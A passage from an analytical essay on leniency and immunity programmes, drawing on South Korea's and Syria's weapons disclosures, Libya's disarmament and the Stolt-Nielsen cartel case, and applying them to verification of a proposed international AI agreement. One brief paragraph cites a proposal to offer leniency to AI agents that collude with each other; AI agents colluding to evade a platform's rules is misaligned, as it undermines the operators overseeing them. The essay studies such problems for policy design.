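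South Korea disclosed that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000. The enrichment averaged about 10% but reached 77%, close to weapons grade, as Dawn reports. South Korea also disclosed that it had produced 150 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s and separated a little plutonium in 1982, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*. Inspectors were already suspicious because they had found traces of plutonium in samples from a site in Seoul, and because South Korea had turned down requests to visit its laser laboratories.

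It is unclear whether the whole South Korean state was hiding the laser work. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that the research institute that did the work told its own ministry only in late June 2004. But a diplomat told The Irish Times (*South Korea made close to bomb-grade uranium*) that the research institute's president, a senior government scientist, had approved the uranium experiments. A government may need its own laboratories to admit violations before it can disclose them abroad.

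After inspecting the sites, the IAEA called South Korea's failure to report the work a serious concern. In November 2004 its Board noted that the quantities were small and that nothing suggested the work had continued, and it welcomed South Korea's corrective steps (IAEA, 2004). The Board did not declare a breach or refer South Korea to the Security Council.

Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that Iran had done much the same things as South Korea but faced endless investigation. The comparison is only partly fair, because Iran was also building an industrial enrichment plant, which an opposition group had exposed in 2002. Still, the Board decides politically how serious a confessed violation is, so a government with fewer friends than South Korea could not count on the same treatment.

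### Syria's partial declaration

Syria disclosed its chemical weapons programme under the threat of bombing. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States prepared to strike. Russia and the United States then agreed that Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrender its stockpile. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had removed them by mid-2014. Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern politics, points out that the OPCW's certificates covered only the weapons and sites that Syria had declared.

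Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons left a lot out. Syria first listed four chemical agents and later added a fifth. Inspectors' samples also contained traces of others that it could not adequately explain (Al-Bab, 2020). In 2016 the OPCW's director-general complained that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible". By October 2024 Syria had amended its declaration 20 times and inspectors still had 26 open questions, according to the SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. When OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, it cooperated even less (Al-Bab, 2021).

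More became known only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) reports that the new authorities gave inspectors full access to sites and staff, but that 19 of the 26 questions were still open in June 2025. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that its team had found dozens of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW (2026) still did not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete.

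Assad had declared enough of his chemical weapons programme to avert the threatened air strikes. He risked little by keeping the rest, because his opponents would have had to rebuild the threat of force to punish the omissions. The United States bombed Syrian sites in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France, but in response to new chemical attacks, not to gaps in Syria's declaration.

### No prize for the first state

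The table sets out what each state had to lose, what pressed it to disclose and who else could have exposed it.

| State | What it still had to lose | What pressed it to disclose | Who else could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Very little; the weapons were gone | Inspectors' suspicions | Its own scientists |
| Libya | An enrichment programme that barely worked | Sanctions, the seized ship, fear of attack | Khan's suppliers; to some extent Iran |
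| South Korea | Old equipment and tiny samples | New reporting duties and inspectors' questions | Its own scientists |
| Syria | Weapons it was using in a civil war | The threat of air strikes | Defectors, suppliers, perhaps its allies |

Only Libya had partners who might confess first, as cartel members fear, and even Libya would not have lost a reward if Iran or Tahir had done so. Iran gave its account in October 2003, two months before Libya's announcement, but gained nothing from being earlier because the account was incomplete. The four governments disclosed after a change of policy or under pressure, and the benefits they received were open to any state that did the same. If there was a race to disclose first, it was among the suppliers, who could have traded evidence for lighter treatment in several countries.

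### Sanctions relief is not immunity

A firm that obtains leniency gets a written promise from an authority that can waive a punishment the firm has not yet suffered. Libya was already under sanctions, so lifting them was more like a reward. Let S be the value of that relief. A state that confesses then loses L + R − S instead of L + R. With F = 100, L = 30, no retaliation and S = 25, a state confesses if the detection risk is above about 4%, compared with 23% if there are no sanctions to lift. If the state thinks relief has only a 40% chance of lasting, S falls to 10 and the threshold rises to about 15%.

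Several governments controlled S in Libya's case, and they cared about more than weapons. The Security Council lifted its sanctions in September 2003, before the confession, because Libya had accepted responsibility for the 1988 Lockerbie bombing and agreed to compensate the families. The United States ended most of its economic sanctions in 2004 but kept Libya on its list of state sponsors of terrorism until 2006. The European Union lifted its arms embargo separately. A foreign ministry can hold back promised relief over an unrelated dispute, which a prosecutor who promises immunity for price-fixing usually can't do.

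Libya could also withhold cooperation. In November 2009 it stopped a flight that was due to take its last highly enriched uranium to Russia and complained that it had not received the benefits it expected. The material left a month later. Both sides could therefore reopen the bargain years after the confession. In 2011, when Gaddafi attacked his opponents, the Security Council and the United States imposed new sanctions within days.

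### Did Libya's fate teach others to keep quiet?

In March 2011 Western and Arab states began bombing Gaddafi's forces under a Security Council resolution to protect civilians. Rebels killed him in October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry claimed that the United States had used promises of security and better relations to disarm Libya before attacking it. After a nuclear test in January 2016, North Korean state media cited Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein as rulers who had given up nuclear programmes and been destroyed. When John Bolton, the US national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, its vice foreign minister, Kim Kye Gwan, angrily rejected the comparison. Trump then said this was not the model he had in mind, but warned that North Korea might share Libya's fate if it refused a deal.

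Defenders of the Libyan bargain reply that Gaddafi gave up no deterrent. The IAEA found that Libya could not design or make nuclear weapon components, and Kim said that Libya had been at an early stage while North Korea already had nuclear weapons. The intervention was also a response to an uprising, and nobody had promised in 2003 to protect Gaddafi from his own people. He had seven years of trade and diplomatic recognition before the uprising. North Korea had tested its first bomb in 2006, so the events of 2011 can't have caused its decision to build one.

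These replies show that the bargain was better for Gaddafi than its critics claim, but they don't refute the lesson for other rulers. A ruler who fears overthrow cares whether giving up his weapons will make him easier to attack, even if the attackers keep every promise they made about the weapons. In the reporting game, L should include this lost protection. North Korea would lose a great deal of it. Libya had little to lose in 2003, though nobody knows what eight more years of work would have produced.

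Syria's case suggests that Gaddafi's fate deters disclosure only to a limited extent. Assad declared his chemical weapons less than two years after Gaddafi's death, when the alternative was immediate air strikes. The precedent may have encouraged him to hide part of the arsenal, although he also had an obvious military use for it.

A government with a secret AI programme would make a similar calculation if it thought its model gave it a military advantage. Forgiving the violation would not compensate it for losing that advantage. The government would be more willing to give up the model if inspectors could assure it that its rivals had no such models.

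### Opening declarations as an amnesty

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each member state 30 days after it takes effect for that state to declare its chemical weapons and any factories that have made them since 1946. The state must then destroy the weapons under inspection. The Convention does not penalise states for having made chemical weapons before they joined, so a state that declares everything starts with a clean record. Hiding a stockpile is a new violation, because it makes the declaration false.

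The Chemical Weapons Convention's declaration process worked as an amnesty, although the Convention doesn't use the word. India had publicly denied having chemical weapons, but declared a stockpile in 1997 and later destroyed it. South Korea did the same but kept its name out of the OPCW's public reports. Iran missed the deadline but eventually declared two former production plants, and the OPCW verified that they could no longer make weapons. Unlike cartel members competing for leniency, none of these governments had to come forward first. They could also describe their disclosures as routine compliance with a new treaty, which must have been easier than admitting to a crime.

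An AI agreement could begin in the same way. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives governments 120 days to register existing clusters, but has no provision for pardoning the people who built them illegally. Suppose a data-centre operator has 1,000 smuggled chips. Registering them would give American prosecutors the serial numbers. The operator would be more likely to register the chips if the United States promised not to use the declaration against anyone who had helped to supply them. Without that promise, the broker who supplied the chips would have a reason to talk the operator out of registering them.

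What happens to the chips matters as much as the pardon. If the operator can keep using them under monitoring, its remaining loss, L, might be only 5. With F = 100 and a 10% risk of detection, its expected loss from hiding them would be 10.5, so it would declare them. If inspectors confiscated them and L were 30, its expected loss from hiding them would be 13, less than the 30 it would lose by declaring them, so it would stay silent.

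An expected amnesty would also encourage smugglers to buy as many chips as possible before it began. Negotiators could limit it to chips delivered before a cutoff date earlier than the announcement of its terms. They would need to check declarations against chip makers' sales records, as the IAEA checked Libya's uranium against its suppliers' documents. Otherwise, a partial declaration like Syria's could help conceal a cluster.

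The amnesty would protect everyone who declared, so partners could safely wait until the last week. Negotiators could make waiting riskier by ending the amnesty for a site as soon as someone else reported that site. After the 120 days, first-reporter immunity would replace the amnesty. Several people might know that a declaration was false, and the first to prove it could escape punishment for helping to prepare the declaration.

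Forbidden models would be harder to account for than chips. The IAEA warned in 2008 that much of the Khan network's sensitive information, including weapon designs, was in electronic form, which made it easier to spread. A developer could declare a model and hand over every machine used to train it while an engineer kept a copy on a portable drive. An opening declaration should therefore state who had access to the model and where every copy had been, so that inspectors would at least know whom to question.

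## Who could grant immunity under an AI agreement, and be believed

An offer of immunity has value only if it comes from someone who controls the punishment and can be trusted to keep the promise. The US Antitrust Division comes close to meeting this standard because it decides whether to charge a cartel member. But Hammond (2009) explains in *Recent Developments Relating to the Antitrust Division's Corporate Leniency Program* that a leniency letter binds only the Division. Another prosecutor could charge the same firm with a related crime, although Hammond knew of no case since 1978 in which one had done so for conduct integral to the cartel.

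Under a proposed AI agreement, several institutions would each control part of the removable sanction, F. National prosecutors and courts would control fines and prison sentences, and an international body might control access to new chips. Other governments could add their own penalties. Scher and colleagues expect members to use economic sanctions and visa bans, and to disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

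The penalty F might also be too small to matter. Scher notes that the draft agreement requires each government to prohibit and prevent banned research but doesn't specify penalties in detail, though he thinks they could include prison. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on minimum penalties before they could offer to waive them.

### The leniency agreement that prosecutors revoked

The Antitrust Division has revoked leniency once, from Stolt-Nielsen, and the dispute that followed lasted more than four and a half years. The ruling that ended it, *United States of America v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A., et al* (Kauffman, 2007), sets out the history. Stolt-Nielsen, which ran tankers for bulk liquids, had been dividing up customers with two rivals, Odfjell of Norway and Jo Tankers of the Netherlands, since 1998. In early 2002 its general counsel, Paul O'Brien, found a memo about the arrangement.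 He told the chairman, Samuel Cooperman, then resigned and sued the company. Stolt-Nielsen introduced a strict compliance policy that March but did not report the cartel. Its lawyer approached the Division only in late November, after the Wall Street Journal had written about O'Brien's lawsuit and an investigation had begun.

On 15 January 2003 the Division signed a conditional agreement not to prosecute Stolt-Nielsen, or any staff who cooperated, for their part in the cartel before that date. The company stated that it had taken "prompt and effective action" to leave the cartel after discovering it. Its evidence led to guilty pleas from both rivals, $62 million in fines and prison for three of their executives.

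Meanwhile, a Jo Tankers employee had told investigators that Stolt-Nielsen went on colluding after March 2002. In April 2003 the Division suspended the company's duty to cooperate. In June the government had Richard Wingfield, a Stolt-Nielsen managing director, arrested, and in March 2004 the Division revoked the company's leniency. Hammond told an interviewer that by then six members of the cartel had said the collusion continued (Vascott, *Scott Hammond on Stolt-Nielsen*). He also objected that Stolt-Nielsen had put Cooperman, who had helped set up the cartel, in charge of its internal inquiry.

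Stolt-Nielsen asked a court to stop the Division from charging it. A judge agreed in January 2005, reasoning that the Division had already received the evidence it bargained for. An appeals court reversed that ruling in *Stolt-Nielsen, S.A. v. United States of America* (Ambro, 2006). It held that courts can rarely stop prosecutors from filing charges, and that a promise not to prosecute protects a defendant from conviction but not from trial. The company would have to wait for an indictment and then use the agreement as its defence. A grand jury indicted Stolt-Nielsen, Cooperman and Wingfield in September 2006.

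The case then went to another judge, Bruce Kauffman, who held a hearing on whether they had broken the agreement. He required the Division to prove a serious breach, and he interpreted any ambiguity in the company's favour because the Division had written the agreement. The text gave no deadline for leaving the cartel, and Kauffman thought "prompt and effective action" meant a diligent effort, even if some illegal contact did not end immediately. He did not believe the rivals' employees who testified that the collusion had continued. Prosecutors had promised them immunity or lighter sentences, and bidding records suggested that Stolt-Nielsen had competed hard for the disputed contracts. He dismissed the indictment on 29 November 2007. Three weeks later the Division announced that it would not appeal, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Will Not Appeal Stolt-Nielsen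 Decision* (2007).

The promise held, but only after an arrest, an indictment and years of litigation. If Stolt-Nielsen had lost, prosecutors could have used everything it had given them to convict it. The Division revised its standard letters in November 2008. Applicants now had to accept the burden of proving that they qualified, and agree not to challenge a revocation in court until prosecutors had charged them. In return, the Division promised companies notice and a meeting before it revoked their leniency. Hammond maintained that the revisions only clarified existing rules. Four lawyers in private practice saw the changes as a direct response to the Division's defeat (Behre, Barcella and colleagues, *DOJ Antitrust Divisions Revised Leniency Program Further Restricts Corporate Options*, 2009). The new letters were clearer, but a company in Stolt-Nielsen's position would probably find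 it harder to win under them.

Flack (2009) argued in a paper for the Washington Legal Foundation that the case may have driven away other firms. The foundation had supported Stolt-Nielsen in court, and nobody can count the firms that stayed away. Lufthansa had confessed to the air cargo cartel by February 2006, during the dispute, so the revocation did not deter every firm. The Division could also point out that it had revoked only one of more than 100 letters since 1993. An authority enforcing a new AI agreement would have no such record, so an early dispute like this one could do it much more damage.

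### Three ways to promise immunity

The broker in the chip-diversion case would lose less if more of these institutions joined in the promise. Suppose he faces a total punishment of 100: 40 from his home country, 30 from the country where the chips are hidden, and 30 from an international body that would ban him from dealing in chips. He would also lose 20 in business if exposed and 10 through retaliation. Any punishment that nobody waives counts towards the remaining loss, L.

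The treaty could require every member to pass a national immunity law that defines the offence, protects the first person or firm to report it, and binds every prosecutor in the country. Courts would also need the power to enforce the promise, as Kauffman did. This would be harder in some countries. Italy's constitution, for example, obliges prosecutors to pursue crimes, so an official there couldn't simply promise to drop a case. The broker would still have to apply in each country separately, and someone else might apply first in one of them. If he can count on immunity only at home, his F is 40 and his L is 80, and he reports only if the risk of detection is above 75%.

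Under mutual recognition, immunity granted by one member would protect him in all of them. This would remove 70 of his punishment and lower the threshold to 50%. National law would have to let a foreign authority's decision block a domestic prosecution. Many legislatures would find this hard to accept, with good reason, because a government could order a firm to break the agreement and then grant it immunity that every other member had to respect. Members could limit this risk by recognising immunity only if the firm reported before any authority knew of the violation and gave its evidence to all of them.

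In the third design, an international body would receive the reports, check the evidence and certify who came first. It could lift its own ban on dealing in chips, but its certificate would be only a recommendation unless national law made it a complete defence in court. Canada's cartel programme divides powers in a similar way. The Competition Bureau runs the programme but has to recommend any revocation of immunity to a separate prosecutor. The Litigator (2008) reported that Canada had revoked immunity from two individuals and never from a company, so this division can evidently work when the two institutions trust each other.

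| Design | What domestic law must provide | Sanctions left in place | Broker's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| National immunity laws | An offence, a minimum penalty and immunity that binds all of the country's prosecutors | Penalties in any country where he isn't first; the international ban | 75% |
| Mutual recognition | A rule that immunity granted abroad blocks prosecution at home | The international ban | 50% |
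| International certifier | A rule that the body's certificate is a complete defence | None of the three, if every member honours the certificate | 25% |

None of the designs would normally stop private lawsuits, confiscation of the chips or punishment by countries outside the agreement. State-secrets laws would still apply unless governments amended them.

A certifier backed by national laws would offer the broker the most, but it would also require the most from governments. It would need a fast, independent tribunal for disputes like Stolt-Nielsen's. If the broker thinks there is a 20% chance that he will lose his immunity after confessing, his threshold rises from 25% to 42%. At first, the United States and China would be unlikely to let an outside body overrule their prosecutors, but a few governments that already trust each other's courts could start by recognizing each other's grants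 of immunity.

Idowu and colleagues suggest offering leniency to AI agents themselves. When agents collude, the first to report it would escape penalties such as a lower score or restricted access. The platform's operator would control those penalties and could program the waiver. This is a different problem from persuading firms, employees or governments to confess.

### Who would confess in the worked cases

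Even a fully credible offer would appeal to some participants much more than to others. In the table, one institution can waive all of F, and a party that trusts its partners to stay silent reports only if the detection risk, q, exceeds the threshold derived earlier, (L + R)/(F + L). The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Case | Party | F | L | R | Threshold | Assumed q |
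|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip diversion | Broker | 100 | 20 | 10 | 25% | 30% |
| Chip diversion | Data-centre operator | 100 | 60 | 10 | 44% | 30% |
| Shared training | Developer | 100 | 300 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| Shared training | Cloud provider | 100 | 40 | 20 | 43% | 20% |
| State programme | Developer | 30 | 200 | 100 | Never reports | 10% |
| State programme | Foreign broker | 100 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 10% |

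In the chip-diversion case, L is small for the broker, who has already been paid, and larger for the operator, who would lose the chips. Detection is fairly likely because inspectors can look for missing serial numbers. With these figures, the broker reports. The operator would stay silent if it trusted him, but it can work out that he has reason to confess. It then does better to try to report first, because even a one-in-four chance of immunity is worth more than the 10 it would lose to retaliation. The result is fragile, though. If the broker's L were 30 instead of 20, his threshold would be 31%, and he would stay silent too.

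In the shared-training case, the developer has the most to lose because inspectors would take its model. The cloud provider has less to lose, but q is lower because the registry lists the run as permitted work. The provider would confess if it thought the developer was more than about 52% likely to do so. It has little reason to think that, because the developer would confess only if it were about 89% sure that the provider was about to report it. The developer's engineers are a bigger threat to the provider than the developer is. If rewards for employees raised q to 45%, the provider would confess even if it trusted the developer completely.

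In the state-programme case, the developer would lose 300 by confessing but only 230 if it were certain to be exposed, so no level of detection would persuade it to confess. The foreign broker is a more promising candidate, but the assumed 10% risk of detection is far below the level at which he would confess.

### Why detection has to come from elsewhere

As in the cartel models, none of these participants would report partners they trusted unless they faced some risk of detection, and that risk has to come from other kinds of verification. Suppose chip tracking has a 15% chance of exposing the scheme in the chip-diversion case, inspections have a 10% chance, and intelligence agencies have a 10% chance. If these chances are independent, the total chance of exposure is about 31%, which is enough to make the broker confess. Without chip tracking, it falls to 19%, and he stays silent. A government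 that cut its inspections because confessions were already exposing violations would soon receive fewer confessions.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify limits on AI research, and several would raise q for people with accomplices. Investigators could interview researchers, look for payments for rented chips or track unusual hiring. They could also run stings, posing as recruiters for a secret project or as chip buyers. A sting would catch a willing seller and might also make other brokers suspect their own customers.

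Legal powers add little to q if nobody expects governments to use them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any facility at short notice, but Scher notes that none ever has. Under an AI agreement, an insider's report could make a government more willing to demand an inspection, because it would know which building to search. The inspectors could then check whether the report was true.

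State programmes are the hardest to detect. Scher thinks AI research is harder to find than past secret weapons programmes, since only data centres and chips leave much physical trace. Immunity would therefore be weakest for state programmes, where ordinary verification is also weakest.

### Planned confessions and false ones

A violator might plan from the start to break the agreement, take the benefit and then confess. If two firms planned this, each would expect to face half the punishment on average, as in the cartel model, and that could wipe out its gains. But a firm that controls the timing, perhaps because only it knows when a forbidden training run will finish, could be sure of confessing first and keep its gains.

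The authority could confiscate those gains, but this would also discourage confession. If the broker had to give up 40 in fees, his L would rise from 20 to 60 and his threshold from 25% to 44%. A sensible compromise would be to let him keep some of the fees if he reported before the run finished, and to confiscate all of them if he waited. American prosecutors have a milder version of this rule. Hammond says that if a firm waits a long time to report a cartel it has discovered, they can limit its immunity to conduct before the date it says it stopped taking part. An AI agreement would need much shorter deadlines, because once a model has been trained, a confession can't guarantee that every copy is gone.

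False confessions are a risk because immunity rewards people for accusing others. Kauffman noted that the rivals' staff had reason both to please prosecutors and to take revenge on the company that had exposed them. A former superior of the Jo Tankers employee testified that he would "say whatever he needed to get his own release, his own immunity". One of Stolt-Nielsen's own managers first said that the collusion had ended in March 2002, then changed his account after the Division threatened to revoke his immunity, and either account could have been the lie.

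Under an AI agreement, a company might also invent a violation to get inspectors into a competitor's data centre, or a government might have one of its companies do so. The authority should therefore grant immunity only when physical evidence supports the confession. Such evidence is fairly easy to get in the chip-diversion case, because inspectors can check whether the chips are in the hidden hall. It is harder to get in the shared-training case, where the developer and the provider could each produce job records and claim that the other's are forged.

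Partial confessions are harder to catch. A broker might report 1,000 diverted chips and keep quiet about another 500. American leniency letters cover only what the applicant reports, so he could still be punished for the other 500, but that would worry him only if someone else might find them. Inspectors would have to compare his account with the manufacturer's sales records, and could offer his partners a smaller reduction in punishment for reporting anything he left out.

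### Dangerous knowledge and reprisals

A full confession to illegal AI research could spread the knowledge that the agreement was meant to contain. Evidence of a forbidden training run might include the code and the model, and a specialist who disabled chip security might have to explain how he did it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. A member government might welcome confessions as a way to learn its rivals' methods.

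An applicant's first report should therefore give names, places, dates and quantities, but no code. A few inspectors could examine the technical evidence at the site, on machines with no outside connection, and report only whether it showed a violation. Scher describes a similar approach to routine checks, in which an AI system would review a company's code and give inspectors only its findings on compliance. However, an applicant could mislead a few inspectors more easily than a larger group, and members would have to trust findings they couldn't check for themselves.

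Reprisals could fall on people who had no part in the decision to confess. If a developer reports a secret state programme from abroad, the government can still arrest staff who stayed behind, or their relatives. The asylum that the draft treaty offers whistleblowers and their families would only partly solve this. Suppose an engineer from such a programme faces a foreign punishment of 50 that immunity would remove, and an L of 20. The harm to her from retaliation would be 120 if she stayed in the country, 60 if she had asylum but her parents did not, and 25 if the whole family was safe. She would report only in the last case, and only if the risk of detection was above 64%.

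A reward could make up the difference. If the authority also paid her 40, she would report at any risk above about 7%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects, and Scher reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Paying rewards out of fines would not work for a state programme, because nobody could expect to collect a fine from the government that ran it. Members would need to set up a fund in advance.

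Even a generous offer of asylum helps only people who can leave the country. A government could take away the passports of everyone who worked on the project, or allow engineers to travel only if their children stayed at home. An engineer's parents might refuse to leave. And a company can't claim asylum, since its buildings, licences and most of its staff would remain in the country it had exposed.
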